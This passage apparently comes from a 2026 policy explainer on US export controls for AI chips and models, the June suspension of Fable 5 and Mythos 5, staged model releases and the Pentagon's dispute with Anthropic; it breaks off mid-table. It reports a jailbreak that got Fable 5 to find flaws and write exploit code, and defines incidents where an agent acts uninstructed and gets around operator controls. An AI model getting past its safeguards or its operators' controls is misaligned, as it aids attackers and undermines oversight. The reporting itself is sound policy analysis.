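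Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad is subject to US export law if the factory used certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories do, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai may need a US licence. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended the rule to more chipmaking machines.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign companies to which nobody may send specified goods without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. It added 140 names in December 2024, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). BIS added Z.ai in January 2025, but the company still released GLM-5.2 afterwards. Listing a company makes chips more expensive and harder for it to get, but it can still rent computers or buy Chinese ones.

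### How the threshold works

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length adjusts for the fact that a chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992 in both cases. The main threshold is 4,800, just low enough to include the A100.

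| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 4 per cent above |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | More than three times |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | About half |

The first version of the rule covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. To cope with the slower connections, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

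BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these criteria in October 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have divided one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the threshold. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A second tier covered weaker chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

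Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is about one per cent below 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, too low to trigger the other test. The H20 is poor for training but good for running finished models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. It reads 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100's 3.35, and TPP doesn't measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia disclosed a charge of $5.5 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

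### Worldwide licences and the control on weights

In the Biden administration's last week, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. Companies based in 18 partner countries and territories, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred. The remaining countries, among them India and Brazil, could each receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Approved data-centre companies could install more. BIS tried to set the length of America's lead by keeping their allowance about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

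The same rule controlled model weights for the first time. Developers needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A training run of that size takes about two months on 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. BIS intended to refuse most applications to export weights outside the 18 partners. It also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers had trained on chips made with American technology. Customers abroad could still use these models over the internet, because the rule restricted where the weights were stored but not access to the running model.

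BIS exempted published weights, however large the model, because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now. Small research groups use them to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies have used them to build products, such as translation tools, that the leading developers lacked the expertise to make.

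A more basic reason is that export licensing depends on reviewing the recipient. An official can ask who is buying a shipment of chips, but published weights have no particular recipient to approve or refuse, so the only way to control them is to forbid publication. US export rules have generally exempted published information, and a ban would have invited a constitutional challenge like the one Daniel Bernstein brought over encryption code.

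Because the rule exempted open models, a company would have needed permission to store a closed model in a guarded data centre in India, but not to release the same model to everyone, including the Chinese armed forces. BIS argued that the best closed models were the dangerous ones and that their owners guarded them closely. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal a model when they could download a better one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open models improved.

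DeepSeek released R1 a week after the rule came out. Epoch AI estimates that training it took a twenty-fifth of the computing power set as the rule's threshold. BIS had called computing power a "reasonable proxy" for capability and promised to consider better measures. R1 was evidence that this proxy would miss some capable models.

Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion rule until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when a new rule deleted all of it, including the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski point out that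 the withdrawal left the underlying law intact, which allowed the department to write its June 2026 letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### From bans to conditional sales

After May 2025, the US government began to allow sales to China of some chips it had withheld. It cleared the H20 that summer and the much faster H200 in December. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to think selling older chips might slow China's effort to make its own, while the US kept its newest designs to itself.

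Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on the sales. From January 2026 BIS considered each application separately. Sellers could ship to China no more than half the quantity they shipped to American customers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. By May the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The Chinese government had advised them against buying, partly because it was concerned that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

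Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200 generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and several internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 or so sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of sales to China, had lost his post as chief executive the week before. The newer Blackwell chips never received approval. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump suggested that week that China might get them in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

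### The rule on rented computers

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in Malaysia. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power, like other cloud services, was not an export. On 19 November 2026 it reversed this position for AI chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an exporter is presumed to know this if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers. Centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

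Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, these chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations but only about five months to train a model like R1. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough computing power to do useful work, but not enough to compete at the frontier. It also cannot easily combine several small rentals, because the rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share a workload.

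The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. Exports to about 40 other countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

A court might strike part of this down. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. Congress has not passed the bill. But the companies best placed to sue depend on BIS for their other licences. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

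### Smuggled and rented chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide a way to do either. Smugglers have taken advantage of this. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on court cases, online advertisements and traders' claims.

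*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that would work only with authorisation over a mobile network, describes some cases of alleged chip smuggling. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers took a similar route with false paperwork. The paper also cites a report that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At $50,000 a chip, that would be 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at that rate, which is within the think tank's range.

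These investigators worked from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had gone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia has since built technology that can verify a chip's location. This could expose a server that was supposed to be in Malaysia but turned up in Shenzhen, though not one that stays in Malaysia and is used remotely by a customer in Shenzhen.

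Renting may have given China more computing power than licensed sales did. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). At the autumn quarter's rate, licensed sales would come to less than $10 billion a year. The forecast is only a rough guide to how much Chinese companies rent, because it may include sales lost for other reasons, such as the new licences for Southeast Asia. Nvidia expected no loss of revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

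### Slower progress or faster substitutes

Supporters of the controls can point to the difference in computing power. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters, about 75 per cent of the capacity was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The survey covered only a minority of the world's clusters, and it counted machines by location, so China's share excludes what Chinese companies rented abroad. Chinese developers also name chips as their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to a smaller training budget. That admission is fairly good evidence, because a company gains little by telling customers what its product lacks.

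Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. Nvidia, which would gain sales if the controls were eased, makes this argument. Its finance chief warned in February 2026 that Chinese chipmakers could "disrupt the structure of the global AI industry", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. Huawei's Ascend 910C, with a TPP of about 12,500, is the leading substitute for Nvidia's chips. Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei chips. However, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia.

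Production figures favour the supporters so far. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while a Bloomberg report on the company's plans implied about 300,000. If all of them were 910Cs, they would equal roughly 160,000 to 240,000 H100s. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong had at least two and a half times as much computing power. According to Bloomberg, Huawei planned to make 600,000 chips in 2026, but even those would have had less computing power than the H200s. Many of Huawei's chips were also not fully Chinese. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, estimated that TSMC had unwittingly made more than two million of the processors inside them for a front company. This explains why the November 2026 rule makes it harder for foreign factories to accept orders for advanced chips from designers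 whom BIS has not approved.

Both claims could be right, since the controls could limit China's computing power now and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in ten years. But China was subsidising chipmakers long before 2022, and the United States had already cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so some of that growth would have happened anyway.

The H200 sales did not show whether Huawei's chips were good enough to compete, because Beijing limited imports and Chinese companies could not choose freely. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. This weakens the case for selling older chips to keep China dependent, because Beijing can refuse to buy them. It may have refused the H200s because of earlier bans, which showed the risk of relying on American suppliers.

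Huawei's output over time would be better evidence of what limits its production. If the company lacked customers, production should have sped up after each ban on Nvidia's chips and slowed when sales resumed. If it lacked chipmaking equipment and fast memory, production should have followed their supply, whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell. In that case, the controls on chipmaking equipment matter more than the controls on chips, and a ban on Nvidia's sales does little to speed up its Chinese rivals. Huawei publishes too little about its production for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

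## United States control of model releases in 2026

Export controls on chips limit what foreign developers can build. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same export law to two finished American models, ten days after President Trump signed an order offering developers a voluntary scheme.

### The scheme in Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, dated 2 June, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a process for models with advanced cyber abilities. The Federal Register text sets out four steps.

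1. **Classified tests.** The agencies develop secret benchmarks of cyber ability and set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. **Designation.** A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
3. **Government access.** The government can use a covered model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives it.
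4. **Choice of partners.** The developer and the government choose these early users together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not say what happens if the tests go badly. A developer that wants its partners to start using a model on 1 October can hand it to the agencies on 1 September, but the order does not say when the public may have it. The order also leaves the agencies to decide what they may do with a model during the 30 days.

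The clause against authorising mandatory licensing applies only to section 3 of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer cannot sue under it to challenge a designation.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the US standards institute, NIST, access to major models for testing before and after release. The order added the secret threshold and the government's role in choosing partners. The research service also warns that spies and criminals will have more reason to attack federal systems if those systems hold sensitive details of many companies' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

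### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that might help an attacker. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless.

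Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that export controls were a reluctant last resort, as quoted by Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its statement of 12 June. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular program and fix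 its flaws.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. It did not explain the security concern in detail. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm warned customers that they might have to check nationality too. If a company's programming tool automatically sent requests to Fable 5, a foreign employee using it could put the company in breach.

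On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still talking to officials about when its other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign, could use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, had returned first, to users the government had approved. This suggests that officials cared at least as much about who had the model as about what it could do.

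Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help the testers. It said it would report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its reports on hackers before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research. These promises go further than the order, which covers only cyber abilities and limits early access to 30 days.

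### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic defended itself mainly by testing weaker models on the task in Amazon's report. It found that three of them, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration. If these findings are right, the directive kept very little from foreign hackers, who could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

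The test does not establish how dangerous the jailbreak was, because it compared only what Amazon's researchers had already obtained from Fable 5, and officials also had to worry about what others might obtain with the same technique. Anthropic replies that the technique worked only on requests within the safety margin, which were probably harmless, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic's post gives no prompts, success rates or numbers of attempts, so an outsider could not repeat the comparison from the post alone.

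Anthropic reports an outside check of the safeguards, but not of this comparison. It says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The end of the controls is ambiguous evidence about the danger, because officials may have concluded that it had always been small, or they may have been satisfied by a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one.

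Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft of a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's description, the June jailbreak would score low on what it adds to existing tools and high on ease of use, since a simple request was enough. The draft includes no method for combining the scores. Developers have an interest in how their own models score, so the scale would be more useful if CAISI or another outsider did the scoring.

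### Whether using a model is an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but it barred every foreign national except lawful residents of the United States and named no military use. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

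Even if the models are controlled technology, a deemed export requires someone to "release" technology or source code to a foreigner. A person who uses Fable 5 receives answers to questions but never sees the model's weights or code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Its rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This exclusion weakens the government's best argument, that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Distillation is also a slow way to extract something that the user never receives directly.

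Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible. Weights are clearly technology, so the department could bar Anthropic's foreign employees from handling them, though that might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. A single answer from a model might also count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled product, such as equipment for cyberattacks. *Harvard Law Review* objects that the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or products.

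On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that using a model is not a release, and that a model and its answers are informational materials, which another statute protects from trade restrictions. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. As in the *Progressive* case in 1979 and Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules, the government gave way before a court could make a final ruling, so officials could try a similar measure later.

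### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to some American users, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news" and said that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) collects these statements.

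It is unclear how much power officials had over the list of customers. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, says that the government vetted them, and PYMNTS says that the administration approved them. If officials could remove names from the list, rather than just see it, they could decide which companies got an advantage over competitors. OpenAI went along with the request but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

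The agencies still had five weeks to finish the framework that would have governed such a request. In July, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) found that the government had still not published any of its procedures, standards or definitions. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and blamed officials for not hiring experts in advance.

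### A finished framework that nobody published

The White House said in early August that the framework was complete. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of its preview. Large companies that have read the rules can prepare for them, but a small developer may not know whether the rules cover its model.

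The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would exclude Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and is one of the few outside testers that do not answer to the American government.

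CAISI, the civilian testing centre in Washington, became less visible over the same months. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president might bring CAISI more money and influence, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings. A centre this small would struggle to check the NSA's judgements even if it were fully independent.

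The NSA's own AI security centre works more openly on some subjects. On 16 October it joined NIST and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They include strict limits on network access, ways to stop an agent quickly, and independent auditors. The agencies also defined a new kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to and gets around its operator's controls.

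### The Accord of 29 September

By then the White House had turned to a lighter approach. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). "Super intelligence" here means AI, and Trump ordered agencies the same day to use the new term in official documents.

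The Accord is one page long and voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes several layers of control. Each company monitors its models in training and in use for problems such as cyber and biological dangers and attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and outside auditors and the company's board provide further checks. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to dates for these measures, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists.

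| Date | What SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance |

The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the White House statement does not require them to publish what the auditors find. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it may also acquire some legal force indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A company that promised an audit and skipped it would find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

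Enforceable rules may still come from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up on 4 October to recommend policy within 120 days. Its head, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, said in an interview that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The force is considering whether to make companies report incidents. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the undersecretary of defence for research among the force's vice chairs and the defence secretary among its members. Defence and intelligence officials will therefore help to write any rules as well as carry out the tests.

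### Whether this amounts to licensing

The table shows how far the scheme, the directive and the request about GPT-5.6 resemble a licence.

| | Scheme in the order | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to get permission | No | Yes, for access by foreigners | No |
| Published criteria | No | No | No |
| Government decided when the public got the model | Not stated | Yes, in effect | Yes, by press accounts |
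| Way to challenge the decision | None in the order | A lawsuit, which ended without a ruling | No formal decision to challenge |

Critics on both sides of American politics call the result de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal group, argues that the directive worked as a threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6 because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says that the system set up by the order was really involuntary from the start.

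The Center for American Progress also says that the directive contradicts the order's promise not to license models. Strictly speaking, it does not, because the department used a different law, which the order did not change. But a developer deciding whether to accept a "voluntary" request would reasonably consider all the powers the government might use in response to a refusal.

The administration can reply that no law requires developers to submit models and that a request leaves the final decision to the company. The evidence for an unofficial licence also comes mostly from two cases in June and July. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials have kept approving releases since then or have gone back to asking for information.

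In one respect the arrangement is harder on developers than a licence, which would also protect its holder. Under the arrangement, even a company that cooperates does not know whether it may keep selling its model. Anthropic said that in the weeks before Fable 5's launch it had worked with the US government and others to test the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. The government shut the model down three days after its release.

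Just Security argued that a mandatory permit system would need a statute, and that courts would quickly block a system without one. Courts may well do so if officials announce a general rule. But in June the government kept two models offline for more than two weeks, and no court ruled on whether it could. An intervention of a few weeks can spoil a product launch and end before a judge rules on it.

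### The case for control and the objections to it

The best argument for government control is that the capability itself is dangerous. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the barrier keeping that ability from the public failed, the harm could come within days, while Congress takes years to pass a law. Anthropic accepts much of this argument, so the dispute is mostly about procedure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days before the directive that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism.

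Supporters of the NSA's role can also argue that judging a cyber threat requires classified knowledge. The agency knows more than any outsider about which flaws foreign intelligence services already use, so it can better judge whether they would learn anything new from a model. Developers also cannot train their models to do well on secret tests, whereas they could deliberately stop just below a published threshold.

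These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, but they do not explain why the White House withheld the whole framework. It could, without helping hackers, publish which kinds of ability the agencies test, how long they may take, who decides, and how a developer can object. The October practices show that the same agencies can write openly about a sensitive subject.

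An appeal is harder to arrange, because the evidence may be classified and a dangerous model may need to come down the same day. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible vote to overturn them. The government could still act quickly, but it would have to justify its decision soon afterwards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also wants remedies that fit the problem. A better classifier resolved the Fable 5 case, and officials could have required one while leaving the rest of the service running. But if Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to make a fix, an official request alone would not have been enough.

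The suspicion of favouritism comes from the timing. The Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military use. After the directive, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that events were proving that decision right. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI, which had a defence contract, to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not their only motive. They treated OpenAI more gently, since it could launch to selected customers and faced no formal order. Published criteria would let outsiders judge whether the two models differed in risk.

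Officials could also favour some customers over others. The Center for American Progress imagines them giving one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under a secret framework the public might not find out if it did.

The free-speech objection has two parts. Legion's complaint treated a model's answers as information that people have a right to receive. The Center for American Progress worries more that an administration that has already issued an order against "woke AI" could privately demand that a developer change a model's political answers as a condition of release. A court would probably be more sympathetic to that kind of claim than to a claim that nobody may restrict a hacking tool. The directive is hard to place between the two because it blocked every use of Fable 5,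 including translation and homework, over a concern about one use.

Control of American releases also does not restrict foreign models. RANE warns that delays could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. Foreign customers now know that the US government can cut off their access overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not read the directive as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, whether it was justified or excessive. A European hospital that lost access in June would still have good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

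Congress could replace these improvised powers with a statute. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and their incoming committee chairs have promised investigations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Her new version would expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trump, who says regulation should not stifle AI, could veto the bill.

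## Military purchasing and the limits suppliers set

A defence ministry can influence AI developers without a new law because it is one of their customers. It can insist on its own terms and exclude a developer that refuses them. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did both to Anthropic.

### What a customer can demand

A developer usually sells its model with a usage policy, a list of things the customer promises not to do with it. A defence ministry can ask the developer to shorten the list, and a large contract gives the developer a reason to agree.

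Classified work makes the policy harder to enforce because the developer hands over a copy of the model, which the ministry and its contractors run on their own secure systems. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this arrangement for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of its model for national security agencies. Anthropic had to trust the department to keep its promise, because it could not see what users typed, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

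If negotiations fail, the ministry can cancel the contract or, in the United States, designate the company a supply-chain risk. The US president also has an emergency power under the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies accept government orders and fill them before others. The Act probably cannot remove a supplier's conditions, because regulations under it let companies reject orders from a buyer that will not meet their regular terms of sale.

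Google's experience with Project Maven shows how such disagreements used to end. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles ruling out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon did not punish the company. It continued Maven with other contractors, such as Palantir, and later gave Google other work. Google removed both promises from its principles in February 2025.

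### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Defense Department cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, and it made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

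That autumn the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

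Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

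The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

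Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, but negotiations continued. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

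| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
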